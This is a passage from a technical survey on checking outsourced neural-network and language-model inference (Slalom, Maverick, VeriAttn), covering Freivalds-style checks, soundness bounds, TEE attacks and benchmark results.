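For 50 layers, the union bound is 50/2⁴⁰, or about 1 in 22 billion. It holds even though every layer uses the same s, because it does not require the events to be independent. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem also includes a negligible term, because the enclave generates s pseudo-randomly.

The bound does not need the factor n. The enclave accepts only if every layer passes, including the first one with a wrong output, and that layer passes with probability at most 1/|S|ᵏ. Dropping n lowers the bound for 50 layers to about one in 1.1 trillion. Merbaum and colleagues use the same argument for a batch of checks that share one challenge.

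### Using the same secret again

The enclave saves work only if it reuses the pair for many images. Tramèr and Boneh note that running a check n times with the same secret multiplies the soundness error by at most n. A million images and 50 layers require 50 million checks, so the probability that any wrong result passes is at most 50,000,000/2⁴⁰, or about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1 in 22,000). A third trial would reduce this bound to about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

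The bound still holds even if the GPU can see whether the enclave accepts each result and adapts its next attempt accordingly. A correct result always passes, so accepting one reveals nothing about s. Rejecting a wrong result reveals only that its particular error does not cancel out. Until a wrong result passes, the GPU can predict every answer, so adapting gives it no advantage over a list of attempts fixed before the enclave draws s. Each attempt on such a list passes with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰.

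Once a wrong result passes, the secret offers little protection. In the earlier example modulo 101, with s = (5, 9), suppose the device adds the error (1, c) to a correct output, trying c = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The check rejects every attempt until c = 78, which passes because 1·5 + 78·9 = 707 = 7·101. The device can then add any multiple of (1, 78) to any correct output without failing the check. This search takes at most 101 attempts, but with Slalom's two trials, a 50% chance of success takes at least 550 billion.

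These figures assume that the enclave reveals only whether a result passed. If it stopped as soon as one trial failed, its response time could show which one. The GPU could then attack the two trials separately, which would take tens of millions of attempts. It would be worse to reveal the difference between the two sides of the comparison, which in the worked example was 9, an entry of s.

The safest policy is to draw a new s after any rejection, since an honest GPU that works properly never fails the check. The GPU then has only one attempt at each secret, so the probability that a wrong result ever passes under a given secret is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, however many images the enclave checks with it. The enclave must also replace s if it may have leaked, and recompute Ws whenever the weights change. If the enclave instead keeps s after rejections, it can replace it on a schedule. For 50 layers, the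 union bound shows that replacing s every 22,000 images keeps the total risk per secret to about one in a million.

Merbaum and colleagues object that Slalom's reusable secret leaks information over repeated queries. The leak is very small if the enclave replaces the secret after a rejection, and their own client also normally reuses secret challenges and replaces them when it detects cheating. Their stronger objection is to the work of preparing each secret. Because s is secret, the verifier has to compute Ws itself, going through all the weights each time it draws a new s. On a desktop computer with the language model Qwen3-32B, they found that preparing a new secret in the standard way took more than 7 seconds, most of it spent reading 32 gigabytes of weights from disk, while their method took about 1.5 seconds.

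### Speed in 2018

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-6700 processor and an Nvidia TITAN XP GPU. The TEE was Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), and the enclave ran on a single thread. The table shows how many times more images per second Slalom processed than an enclave that ran the whole network itself.

| Network | Checking results | Checking results and hiding inputs |
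|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | up to 20.3 times | 10.7 times |
| MobileNet | 3.6 times | not reported |
| MobileNet, simplified | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times | 4.4 to 9.0 times |

VGG16 gained the most partly because its weights did not fit in protected memory, so an enclave running the network by itself had to keep moving encrypted data in and out. But this does not explain most of the gain. On the same processor without SGX, checking VGG16 with a precomputed pair was still 19.5 times faster than running it.

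MobileNet gained less because its design already removes most of the arithmetic. Half of its convolutions apply one three-by-three filter to each channel separately, which takes nine multiplications per input number. The check takes about two, so it saves little work compared with recomputing the result. The simplified version of MobileNet has no non-linear step between these convolutions and the ones that follow, so the enclave can check each pair as a single linear layer.

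The ResNets, a family of deeper image classifiers, gained more with depth because most of the extra layers had many channels, and checking saves the most on such layers. The results with hidden inputs are less certain for this family because they come from a preliminary version that did the required amount of work but did not construct the masks properly.

All these speedups are relative to the enclave's own speed, which is slow at 16 images per second for MobileNet. A 3.6-fold speedup would raise that to about 58, still only a sixteenth of the GPU's speed without checking. The GPU accounted for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, so a faster GPU would have made little difference.

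### Hiding the input from the GPU

Slalom can also keep the image secret from the GPU. For each layer, the enclave draws a random vector r, called a mask, and computes u = rW in advance. When the input x arrives, the enclave sends x + r to the GPU. The GPU returns (x + r)W, which equals xW + u, and the enclave subtracts u to get xW.

With the earlier weight matrix, whose rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and arithmetic modulo 101, take the input (1, 1) and the mask (40, 70). The enclave computes u = (48, 57) in advance. It sends the masked input (41, 71) to the GPU, receives (52, 63) and subtracts u to get the correct output, (4, 6). If the mask is uniformly random, the masked input reveals nothing about the input, because every input is equally likely to produce (41, 71). The enclave must use each mask only once, since subtracting two inputs masked with the same values would reveal the difference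 between the original inputs. The masking does not hide the weights from the GPU.

Computing u takes as much work as computing the layer. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues (2024), in *Slalom at the Carnival*, point out that preparing and using the masks takes longer in total than running the network in the enclave. Slalom therefore helps only if the server has quiet periods to prepare masks, and it has to stop if the masks run out. They also found that Slalom's published code computed u outside the enclave, which a comment in the code describes as insecure. The measured speeds therefore leave out most of the time that privacy adds.

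Bruhns and colleagues proposed making the masks from random vectors that aren't secret. The GPU generates 453 of these vectors for a layer and multiplies each by W, and the enclave stores both the vectors and the products. For each new input, the enclave secretly picks a random subset of the vectors and adds them to form the mask. Adding the corresponding products gives u without any multiplication. Bruhns and colleagues estimated from the speeds of an Nvidia H100 GPU and a newer SGX processor that this would make the preparation 2.2 to 11 times faster.

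Merbaum and colleagues found that these masks leak information about the input. Suppose, for example, that the only public vector is (2, 3), so the mask is either (0, 0) or (2, 3). Three times the first entry minus twice the second is zero for both masks, so the GPU gets the same value for this quantity from the masked input as it would from the real input. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, 453 public vectors leave at least 3,643 independent quantities of this kind, all of which the GPU can compute.

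The security proof of Bruhns and colleagues relies on a theorem about subset sums of single numbers in a very large field. A layer's inputs are long vectors of much smaller numbers, which lets the GPU find quantities that the masks leave unchanged. The flaw affects only privacy, and Freivalds' check still detects wrong results.

### The design today

Tramèr and Boneh expected TEEs to remain at least ten times slower than the best untrusted hardware. That is no longer true in general, because Nvidia has added a confidential-computing mode to its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the GPU starts in a protected state and encrypts its connections to the main processor and to other GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Hopper, the first generation to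 offer this mode commercially, ran heavy computations at close to normal speed but transferred data more slowly.

A provider can therefore run a whole language model inside a TEE without delegating anything. This includes attention, where Slalom's precomputation doesn't help because there is no fixed matrix. However, the client then has no check on the arithmetic. Attestation identifies the running code but doesn't detect a defective chip that returns a wrong sum.

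Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is replacing SGX with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine instead of a single program. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, adds that Intel promises security updates for SGX until the early 2030s.

The newer TEEs have serious weaknesses too. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers used a device costing under $1,000 to observe the traffic between a server's processor and memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, including some keys that sign attestations. With these keys, an attacker can also defeat Nvidia's GPU attestation and run AI workloads with no protection. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations.

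In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board that drops writes to memory. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, and treats it as current. They used this to forge attestation reports on TDX. Both attacks need physical access to the server, but the operator, whom Slalom's client does not trust, has that access.

Other attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, can forge attestations or read and change memory that SEV-SNP is supposed to protect. *SKYFALL* describes another attack on AMD processors, which recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the cache.

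Any of these capabilities would undermine Slalom. An attacker who can read the enclave's memory can steal s and construct wrong results that pass, and one who can change the memory can bypass the check. Forging an attestation is simpler still, because the client could then be talking to an imitation enclave that checks nothing. Drawing s only after the GPU has answered would make stealing it pointless, but it would not stop the other two attacks. In 2018 Tramèr and Boneh considered most side channels a minor concern, since a neural network performs the same operations whatever its input. That argument applies to attacks based on observing a program's behaviour from outside, but not to those that read its memory directly.

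Operators also make mistakes with TEEs that work as designed. Miller describes a breach at Phala, which sells TEE-based inference, where the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code in November 2026 through a flaw in the software inside the TEE. Attackers can also target the connection between client and enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, and none prevented an attacker from relaying a genuine server's attestation while the client sent its data to a compromised machine.

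Slalom's division of labour still makes sense where trusted hardware is scarce. Merbaum and colleagues describe a data centre in which one GPU, running in a TEE, offloads most of its work to untrusted accelerators over a fast link. The client's computer could also act as the verifier. This would remove the need for a TEE, but bring back the problem of sending every layer's output over a network.

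Training a network on an untrusted GPU is harder to check than using a finished one. Training consists largely of the same kinds of linear operations, so Freivalds' check applies, but the weights change after every batch of examples, which invalidates Ws and any products the enclave has prepared for masking. Quantisation is also harder because the weights vary widely in size during training. Tramèr and Boneh suggested using very large batches, so that the verifier could check many examples together between weight updates, but they left the problem open.

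## Maverick: a client checking a language model token by token

A client that checks results on its own computer doesn't need trusted hardware at the provider. Maverick, which Merbaum and colleagues first published in September 2026, lets a client do this for open language models with up to 400 billion parameters, even on a laptop. The provider does no computation beyond running the model, but it has to send the client far more data than the text of the reply.

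### The cost of a single vector

A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, with each linear layer handling many input vectors at once. Each token of the reply then needs another pass, with only one new vector per layer. The model cannot combine these passes because each token depends on the one before it.

For a single input x, Freivalds' check of the prover's answer y saves no work, because multiplying the weight matrix W by the random vector s takes as much work as computing xW. Slalom's precomputed secret avoids repeating this multiplication for each input, but every new secret requires another pass through all the weights.

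A sparse challenge, which has only a few non-zero entries, requires much less computation. If s has t non-zero entries, Ws combines only t columns of W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and t = 31, this takes 126,976 multiplications, 132 times fewer than the full product.

But the check then skips every output whose entry in s is zero. If only one of the m outputs is wrong, as can happen after someone alters a single weight, the check catches the error only if one of the t non-zero entries falls on that output. It therefore misses the error with probability 1 − t/m, which is 99.2% for t = 31 and m = 4,096. Reducing this to 2⁻⁴⁰ by repetition would take about 3,650 trials, which together require 28 times as much computation as recomputing the product.

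### Spreading the error

Maverick solves this problem with an error-correcting code, which turns a list of m numbers into a longer list of N numbers. In a linear code, each number in the longer list is a weighted sum of the original ones, so encoding means multiplying by a fixed matrix G with m rows and N columns. The code's relative distance, δ, is the smallest fraction of non-zero entries that the encoding of a non-zero list can have.

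Let d = y − xW be the error in the prover's answer. Even if d has only one non-zero entry, its encoding dG has at least δN non-zero entries, so a few randomly chosen positions are likely to include one. The client therefore encodes the answer as yG and applies the sparse challenge e, which now has N entries, to yG. It compares (yG)e with x(Qe), where Q = WG is the encoded weight matrix. A correct answer always passes, because (xW)G equals x(WG).

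In the earlier example, arithmetic is modulo 101 and the weight matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). The code turns (a, b) into (a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b). Unless a and b are both zero, at most one of these four numbers is zero, so δ is 3/4. Encoding the rows of W gives Q, with rows (1, 3, 5, 7) and (3, 7, 11, 15).

For the input (1, 1), the correct output (4, 6) has the encoding (4, 10, 16, 22), which is the sum of the two rows of Q. The device with the altered weight returns (4, 7), which the client encodes as (4, 11, 18, 25). The error affects one of the two outputs but three of the four encoded positions. If the challenge has a single non-zero entry, say 9 in the third position, the client compares 18·9 = 61 with 16·9 = 43 and rejects the answer. The client would miss the error only if the non-zero entry were in the first position, which has probability 1/4. Without the code, a client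 using a challenge with one non-zero entry would miss the error half of the time.

### How often a wrong answer passes

A wrong answer can pass one trial in two ways.

First, all t non-zero entries of e may fall where the encoded error is zero. At most a fraction 1 − δ of the positions are zero, so the first entry falls on a zero with probability at most 1 − δ. The entries occupy different positions, so each one that falls on a zero leaves fewer zeros for the next. The probability that all t entries fall on zeros is therefore at most (1 − δ)ᵗ.

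Otherwise, at least one entry of e falls on a non-zero part of the encoded error. As in the proof for Freivalds' check, only one value of this entry makes the total zero. The client chooses the entry uniformly from the |F| − 1 non-zero elements of the field F, so it picks that value with probability at most 1/(|F| − 1).

The soundness error of one trial is at most the sum of the two:

(1 − δ)ᵗ + 1/(|F| − 1).

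Each further trial with an independent challenge multiplies the bound by the same amount. To bring the error down to 2⁻ᵏ, Merbaum and colleagues give these formulas for the number of trials ℓ and the number of non-zero entries t, both rounded up:

ℓ = k / (log₂(|F| − 1) − 1)

t = max(log₂(|F| − 1), k + 1) / (−log₂(1 − δ)).

For a field with about 2³¹ elements, a target error of 2⁻⁴⁰ and a code with δ = 0.2, ℓ is 40/30, which rounds up to 2, and t is 41/0.322, which rounds up to 128. This t is larger than necessary, because each of the two trials needs an error of only 2⁻²⁰, and 63 non-zero entries are enough for that.

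Merbaum and colleagues benchmark single products using the prime 15·2²⁷ + 1 (2,013,265,921) and a code with a target distance of 1/2. The formula gives t = 41, but they use 31 entries and two trials. This is enough because 31 entries already make the first term of the bound smaller than the second, which is about one in two billion and does not depend on t. Over two trials, the soundness error is less than one in 10¹⁸.

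These figures hold only if the code has its assumed distance. The benchmark uses a repeat-accumulate-accumulate code, which depends on random choices. It repeats each number eight times, shuffles the list, multiplies each entry by a random non-zero number and replaces each entry with the running total. It then repeats the last three steps. Encoding is fast, taking at most 4N operations, but there is a small probability that the random choices produce a weak code. This probability adds to the soundness error, though it falls steeply as N grows. A provider that made these choices itself might search for a weak code, so they should come from randomness outside its control. Reed–Solomon codes, such as the one in the small example, have a guaranteed distance.

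### Preparing in public

Computing Q takes much longer than computing one product, but Q depends only on the weights and the code. If both are public, someone can compute Q once for all clients and later requests. Merbaum and colleagues call this transparent preprocessing, because Q contains no secret and anyone can check it by repeating the computation or by verifying a proof, if the publisher attaches one. Even the untrusted provider can therefore publish Q.

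The client can draw e after the prover has answered, so that it has no secret to protect between requests. The table shows how long this took on one thread of an Intel Xeon Platinum 8562Y+ server processor, without network delays. The last column includes the time to hide the input from the server.

| Size of the square matrix | Computing the product | Checking it | Checking it and hiding the input |
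|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.25 ms | 0.25 ms | 0.41 ms |
| 4,096 | 8.24 ms | 0.91 ms | 1.56 ms |
| 16,384 (2¹⁴) | 135.12 ms | 3.95 ms | 7.27 ms |

For small matrices, delegating the product saves the client no time. At the largest size, the client's total work is 18.6 times faster than computing the product, and the check alone is 34 times faster. Preparing this matrix took about 273 seconds. A client that did the preparation alone would recover that time after roughly 2,100 products, or about 2,100 generated tokens, since a language model typically uses each matrix once per token.

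Merbaum and colleagues also compared Maverick's method with schemes in which the prover must construct a proof. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a much larger field, Maverick's method took 0.422 seconds from start to finish. A 2017 scheme by Dumas and Zucca, designed for matrix-vector products, took 1.056 seconds, and a general-purpose proof took 82 seconds.

### From the prompt to a checked reply

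Checking a whole reply involves more than checking products, because the client also has to know the correct input to each one. When the prompt doesn't need to be hidden from the provider, Maverick works as follows:

1. The client sends the prompt, and the server runs the complete model, including the non-linear steps.
2. With each token, the server sends the output of every product with a weight matrix. For Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 blocks, there are 257 of these products: four per block and a final one that gives every possible next token a score.
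3. The client converts its own copy of the prompt into vectors, using a stored table. It then repeats the non-linear steps on the outputs it receives, which gives it the input to each product.
4. The client checks that each output is the product of that input and the correct weights.
5. The client checks that the server chose the token with the highest score. If the service chooses tokens randomly, the two sides can agree on a random seed beforehand.

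The server cannot skip a block or use a different input without being detected, because the client computes every input itself. A router that rewrites the prompt also makes the check fail, because the client starts from the original prompt. The last step would catch a fault like the 2025 token-selection bug in Anthropic's service. The check would not detect tampering that happened before Q was computed.

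The client must compute attention itself, because attention has no fixed matrix to encode in advance. Attention for each new token uses all the earlier tokens, so the client's work per token grows with the length of the conversation.

The client's non-linear steps must also match the server's bit for bit. If a laptop and a data-centre GPU rounded an exponential differently, the client would compute a slightly different input and reject an honest answer. The international standard for floating-point arithmetic guarantees identical results only for a few basic operations, including addition, multiplication, division and square roots. Merbaum and colleagues therefore built every non-linear step from these operations, in a fixed order, and avoided the usual mathematical libraries. An honest provider has to run this version of the model, so it can't just add the check to its existing software.

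### Checking at once or at the end

The client can check each token before showing it to the user, which Merbaum and colleagues call real-time verification. In optimistic verification, the client shows tokens immediately and checks the whole reply at the end. A coding agent using optimistic verification would have to wait for that final check before executing any of the model's commands.

Checking at the end lets the client combine many products into one. For each weight matrix W, it gives every token a secret random coefficient and keeps two running totals, one of the inputs and one of the outputs, both weighted by these coefficients. If every output is correct, the total of the outputs equals the total of the inputs multiplied by W, so the client only has to check this one product. Wrong outputs go undetected only if their weighted errors cancel in the total. For example, errors of +1 and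 −1 in the same position for two tokens cancel only if the two coefficients are equal. The probability that errors cancel is 1/|F|, and a second pair of totals with new coefficients reduces it to about 2⁻⁶². The client always checks the prompt this way because the model processes all of its tokens in one pass.

Merbaum and colleagues also describe a way to check products with many different matrices together. Computing Qe for each matrix then takes the most work, so after the server has fixed all its outputs, the client reveals e and asks the server to compute these vectors. The client checks them with a second code and a second sparse challenge, e′. This check takes little computation because both challenges are sparse. If e′ has t′ non-zero entries, the client reads only t × t′ numbers from a precomputed table and makes one pass through the vectors for each trial. The soundness error is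 at most the sum of the errors of the two stages. The method reduces the client's work but adds a round of communication and some work for the server.

### Integers that never wrap around

The check requires exact integers, so Maverick quantises the weights and inputs by dividing each number by a step size and rounding the result. The weights for each output have their own step size, chosen so that the weight with the largest magnitude becomes 127 or −127, which fits in 8 bits.

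The step for the inputs must be small enough to preserve accuracy but large enough to keep every output within the range of the field. Let q be the field's prime, and let L be the largest sum of the absolute values of the integer weights feeding into any one output. Maverick limits the integer inputs to the range from −A to A, where A·L is at most (q − 1)/2, so no output can wrap around, whatever the prompt.

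With 4,096 inputs, for instance, L is at most 127·4,096 = 520,192. Half of q − 1 is 1,006,632,960, so A can be at least 1,935. Each input can therefore take at least 3,871 values, or almost 12 bits of precision. Most weights are smaller than 127, which allows a larger A.

After each product, the client multiplies the integer output by the two quantisation steps to get an ordinary number, applies the non-linear function and quantises the result again. This resets the range of the integers at every layer. If the whole network ran in the field, as some proof systems require, the bound would grow with each product and the field would have to be much larger.

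Merbaum and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts a text. Lower values are better. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, the results were as follows:

| Model | Released weights | With Maverick's quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7.9435 | 7.9464 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.6744 | 3.6748 |
| Llama 4 | 5.1508 | 5.1414 |

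The differences are at most 0.2%, and Llama 4's perplexity fell slightly. However, the released weights used in this comparison for Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 were already 8-bit, so the figures leave out any loss from that earlier conversion.

### Speed on a laptop and a desktop

Merbaum and colleagues tested two clients. The first was a Lenovo laptop with an 8-core Intel Core Ultra 7 268V processor, 30 gigabytes of memory and no separate GPU. The second was a desktop limited to four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of main memory, with an RTX 4080, a consumer GPU that has 16 gigabytes of its own memory. Both connected to the servers at 1 gigabit per second, with a round trip of about 10 milliseconds. Qwen3-32B ran on one A100 GPU, and Llama 4, which has 400 billion parameters, ran on four H200s.

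| Model | Client | Tokens per second, checked | Compared with running the model locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Laptop | 8 | more than 200 times faster |
| Qwen3-32B | Desktop | 18 | 81 to 110 times faster |
| Llama 4 | Laptop | 7 to 15 | cannot run locally |
| Llama 4 | Desktop | 24 to 33 | cannot run locally |

The large speedups for Qwen3-32B partly reflect a slow baseline. The model does not fit in either computer's memory, so the local program, llama.cpp, had to read part of it from disk for every token. A reply of 128 tokens took the laptop almost an hour this way. Maverick's absolute speeds are more informative, and they are high enough for a conversation.

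Although Llama 4 is 12 times larger than Qwen3-32B, it ran faster on the desktop. It uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so the server has fewer outputs to send. On both clients, Llama 4 slowed down as the prompt grew, because the client's computation became the bottleneck.

Checking took little of the total time for Qwen3-32B, 8.5 milliseconds on the laptop and 4.8 on the desktop, so postponing it to the end of the reply gained at most 8%. For comparison, the paper cites Anthropic's figures for its proof system FlashProve, which takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 GPU to prove one token of the same Llama 4 model after a 1,024-token prompt.

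### Bandwidth and storage

The network was the main limit for Qwen3-32B. The server sends about 13.8 megabytes for each token, even after compressing each number from four bytes to about 2.9 on average. Sending this takes 0.12 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, and would take more than a second at 100 megabits per second, a common speed for home connections.

Long prompts also require a lot of data transfer, because the laptop needs the outputs for every token in the prompt. If each prompt token takes about as much data as a generated one, a 1,024-token prompt requires transferring around 14 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes, before the first word of the reply appears. The laptop still got its first token about twice as quickly as it did with llama.cpp.

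A client with a GPU can reduce the traffic by computing some of the products itself. It first stores the matrices with the fewest inputs, because they take up the least memory for each output the server no longer has to send. The desktop held 71 of Qwen3-32B's 256 block matrices in 11.1 gigabytes, which reduced the traffic to 7.1 megabytes per token. It also processed the whole prompt locally, which was practical because it had to read each layer from disk only once for all the prompt's tokens. This required a 31-gigabyte copy of the weights.

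The laptop needed much less storage. For Qwen3-32B, it stored 1.65 gigabytes. The table for converting tokens into vectors took up 1.57 gigabytes of this, and the data for the checks, including the step sizes, took up only 84 megabytes. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes, the laptop stored 3.3 gigabytes.

These small figures depend on reusing secret challenges. In the main tests, the client had computed Qe in advance for a few challenges and used those challenges for every request. Each check then works much like Slalom's, and the error-correcting code does not make it faster. The code helps when the client wants new challenges, because it lets the client read a small part of Q instead of all the weights.

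Merbaum and colleagues tested this on the desktop by replacing the challenges after every request. For short requests, the client processed 1.5 to 3 times as many tokens per second as with Slalom's preparation method, and the first token arrived in a third to a fifth of the time. With a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply, the client processed tokens equally fast with either method, because it could prepare the next secret in the background.

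The drawback is the size of Q. In this test, Merbaum and colleagues used a Reed–Solomon code that doubles the number of entries, and each entry takes four bytes instead of one, so Q takes 256 gigabytes for Qwen3-32B. Each replacement reads only 747 megabytes of it. With the same code, Q would take about 3.2 terabytes for Llama 4. With the code from the benchmark of single products, which makes lists eight times as long, Q would take about a terabyte even for Qwen3-32B. A client that replaces its challenges only after it detects cheating has little reason to store so much data.

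### Hiding the prompt, and a protocol with two servers

Maverick can also hide the prompt from the server by adding a mask to each input, as Slalom does. It forms the mask from a secret, sparse combination of public vectors and uses precomputed products to remove the mask's effect from the result. Bruhns and colleagues' masks leaked information because they drew on too few public vectors. In Maverick's benchmark, there are eight times as many public vectors as the layer has inputs, and each mask for a 4,096-input layer combines 157 of them with random coefficients. The secrecy of the prompt depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem called learning parity with noise, but the soundness of the check does not.

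With masking, the client must receive the result of each product before it can prepare the next input. Each token of Qwen3-32B therefore takes 257 round trips, which add up to more than 2.5 seconds if each round trip takes 10 milliseconds. Masking is practical only over very fast links, such as one between a trusted and an untrusted GPU in the same machine.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a different approach, in which the client uses two servers and checks the result with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. Neither server learns anything about the prompt, even if both deviate from the protocol, as long as they don't cooperate. The servers do no work beyond ordinary inference, and the protocol is about 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier system that hides the prompt but doesn't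 check the result.

For Llama 2-70B, the client needs 179 megabytes of storage, compared with the 140 gigabytes required to run the model. Merbaum and colleagues acknowledge that this is a substantial advantage over Maverick's precomputed matrices.

In exchange, the client has to trust more people. Merbaum and colleagues point out that whoever prepares the checking information must not collude with the server doing the computation. This could be a problem when a developer publishes a model and also sells access to it, as Moonshot does with Kimi. Maverick doesn't rely on such a party, because anyone can recompute Q from the weights. It also needs only one server.

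Gupta and colleagues' soundness guarantee is computational, meaning that it assumes the server cannot solve certain hard mathematical problems, whereas Maverick's bound for matrix products doesn't need this assumption. The difference matters less in practice, because a client that checks a reply immediately only needs the problems to be hard at that moment. Most users are more likely to choose based on whether they can find two independent providers and whether they trust the model's owner.

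## VeriAttn and measured GPU checks: verification with rounded arithmetic

Slalom and Maverick convert a model's numbers to integers, so the verifier can require both sides of Freivalds' check to be equal. Most providers instead run models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each step. To check such a model without changing it, the verifier has to accept small differences between the two sides, and a larger tolerance lets a dishonest prover hide more error.

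### Why honest processors disagree

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If the processor adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

A GPU splits each long sum among many circuits and then combines the partial sums. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, explains that the chip's design fixes the order of addition within small blocks, while software sets the rest of the order based on the shapes of the matrices. A server that handles more requests at once multiplies larger matrices, so other customers' requests can change the last digits of the numbers computed for a reply. GPU generations also differ in how they approximate functions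 such as the exponential.

The differences are small. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, multiplied random matrices with 16,384 rows and columns in 32-bit arithmetic on an Nvidia H100 and an AMD MI300X. The results differed from a more precise calculation by about 0.0002 on average and about 0.005 at most, in products whose entries are typically around 128. Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which round more coarsely. FP16 keeps about three significant digits, and BF16 keeps between two and three.

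Even errors this small make an equality test fail. In the earlier worked example, the correct output for the first input was (4, 6), and with s = (5, 9) both sides of the check came to 74. In ordinary arithmetic, an honest GPU that returned (4.001, 5.998) would give 73.987 instead of 74. The verifier therefore has to accept any difference up to some tolerance τ. If τ is 0.05, the verifier still rejects the device with the altered weight, which produced a difference of 9, but it accepts a deliberate error of 0.005 in either output.

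The exact bound no longer holds once the check allows a tolerance. Modulo a prime, multiplying by a random number spreads a non-zero error evenly over the field, so an error of 1 is as easy to detect as an error of 50. In rounded arithmetic, a small error produces a small difference that may fall within the tolerance, so smaller errors are more likely to pass.

### How the size of an error affects detection

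The calculation is simplest if the verifier draws each entry of s from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let d be one row of the error matrix, and let ‖d‖ be its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The test value for this row is

d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ + … + dₙsₙ.

A sum of independent normal variables is normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances, here d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ². The test value therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation ‖d‖. Its distribution depends only on the length of d, however the prover spreads the error among the outputs.

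The row passes if its test value lies between −τ and τ. After dividing by ‖d‖, this is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within τ/‖d‖ of zero. The bell curve is never higher than 1/√(2π) and the interval is 2τ/‖d‖ wide, so the probability is at most

√(2/π) · τ/‖d‖, or about 0.8 · τ/‖d‖.

The bound is close to the exact probability for large errors, but when ‖d‖ equals τ, the bound is 80% and the exact probability is 68%. The table shows exact probabilities for one wrong row.

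| Length of the error | Passes one trial | Passes ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100τ | 0.8% | about 1 in 10²¹ |
| τ | 68% | 2.2% |
| τ/2 | 95% | 63% |
| τ/4 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Repetition works well against errors much longer than τ but hardly helps against much shorter ones. An error of length τ/4 fails a trial only if a normal variable is more than four standard deviations from its mean, which happens about once in 16,000 trials.

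Lowering τ would catch smaller errors, but would also reject honest provers. An honest rounding error e also gives test values with standard deviation ‖e‖. Checking 4,096 rows with ten vectors produces 40,960 test values. If all the rows have rounding errors of similar length, two or three of these values will typically exceed 4‖e‖, so τ has to be higher than that. A prover can then add an error as large as the honest rounding and almost always pass. The verifier could estimate ‖d‖ more precisely by averaging the squares of many test values, but it still could not distinguish a deliberate error from rounding of the same size.

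### VeriAttn: checking attention on the GPU

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, which uses this Gaussian check for attention. Slalom's method can check the layers with fixed weights but handles attention poorly. VeriAttn's verifier runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, next to an untrusted GPU.

Attention consists of several parallel computations called heads. In each head, every token has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors of typically 64 or 128 numbers. The model takes these steps:

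1. It multiplies each token's query by the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and divides by a constant. The results are called scores.
2. It takes the exponential of each score.
3. It uses the exponentials as weights to add up the corresponding values.
4. It divides each sum by the total of its exponentials.

Under Slalom's division of labour, the GPU would do the multiplications in steps 1 and 3, and the TEE would do steps 2 and 4. The GPU would have to send the scores to the TEE, and the TEE would have to send the weights back. A 6,000-token prompt has about 18 million scores per head, and the TEE's processor is slow at computing exponentials. VeriAttn instead lets the GPU do the first three steps without interruption. The GPU then sends the exponentials and the sums to the TEE, which checks them and does the final division.

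The TEE checks the sums with the Gaussian test. Let E be the matrix of exponentials, V the matrix of values and U the GPU's claimed product EV. The TEE draws a secret vector w and compares E(Vw) with Uw. For a prompt of L tokens and values of length h, this takes about L² + 2Lh multiplications instead of L²h.

V depends on the prompt, so the TEE cannot compute Vw before the request arrives. But each new token of the reply adds only one row to V, so the TEE keeps Vw from the previous step and appends one number, the new row multiplied by w. This gives it much of the benefit that Slalom gets from fixed weights.

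### Checking an exponential without computing it

Freivalds' check applies only to linear operations, so the exponentials need a different test. VeriAttn uses the fact that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. For each score sᵢ, the GPU claims a value yᵢ that should equal e^(sᵢ). The TEE raises each yᵢ to a secret random whole-number power aᵢ, multiplies the results and takes the logarithm. If every value is correct, this equals

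a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₗsₗ.

Suppose the scores are 1 and 2, and the secret powers are 3 and 2. The correct exponentials are about 2.718 and 7.389, and 2.718³ × 7.389² is about 1,097. The natural logarithm of this product is 7, which equals 3·1 + 2·2. If the GPU returns a value for the second exponential that is 1% too high, the logarithm rises by 2 × ln 1.01, or about 0.02.

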